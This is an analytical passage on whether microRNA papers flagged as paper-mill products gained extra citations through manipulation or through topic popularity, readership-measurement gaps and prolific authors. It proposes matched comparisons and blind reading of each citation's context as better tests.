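A fashionable topic can lead to both formulaic abstracts and more citations. When hundreds of laboratories start to study the same kind of molecule, they use the same methods and describe them in similar words. They also cite recent work on the topic, so new articles quickly collect citations. This citation advantage shrinks as interest fades. A model trained on mill papers about microRNAs might flag many honest papers from such a field.

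This would account for the large gap in the first years after publication, which either fashion or purchased citations would produce. It could also account for much of the mutual citing. If half the papers on a group of RNAs are flagged, and their authors choose references at random from papers on that subject, half of those references will be to flagged papers. Random choice from all 20 journals would give only 12%. Researchers normally cite work on their own topic, so a figure far above 12% does not prove that the citations were arranged.

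Rediff reports that flagged papers had fewer readers and online accesses than other papers, despite their extra citations. This is harder to explain by the popularity of their topics, which should attract readers as well as citations. Authors have no need to open a paper if they cite it because a mill told them to, or if they bought a manuscript with the reference list already in place.

Low readership doesn't fully rule out the innocent explanation, because access counts can miss readers. Both BMC journals are free to read, and people can download their articles from PubMed Central, a public archive, without visiting the publisher's website. If "readers" means people who saved a paper in reference software such as Mendeley, the count also depends on which software researchers use. Researchers in China probably wrote many of the flagged papers and many of the papers that cite them, and their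 habits may differ from those of researchers elsewhere. Honest authors sometimes cite a paper after reading only its abstract.

A small group of very productive researchers could have a similar effect. If 50 people each write ten papers a year on one topic, an article may receive many citations from few readers.

For these reasons, comparing all flagged papers with all unflagged ones can't show whether manipulation explains the citation gap, even within the same 20 journals. 许 mentions no matching by topic. A better comparison would pair each flagged paper with an unflagged one on the same kind of molecule, from the same journal, country and year. If the gap disappeared, fashionable topics and differences between journals would be the likely explanation. If flagged papers still had more citations and fewer readers, manipulation would be much more likely.

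Reading the citations in context could provide more direct evidence. An expert who didn't know which papers were flagged could read the sentences around a few hundred citations and judge whether each cited paper supports the point. A paper on osteosarcoma might reasonably cite a study of the same microRNA in liver cancer. A run of references to unrelated work by unconnected authors would be much harder to explain by a topic's popularity, especially if the same run appeared in several papers.
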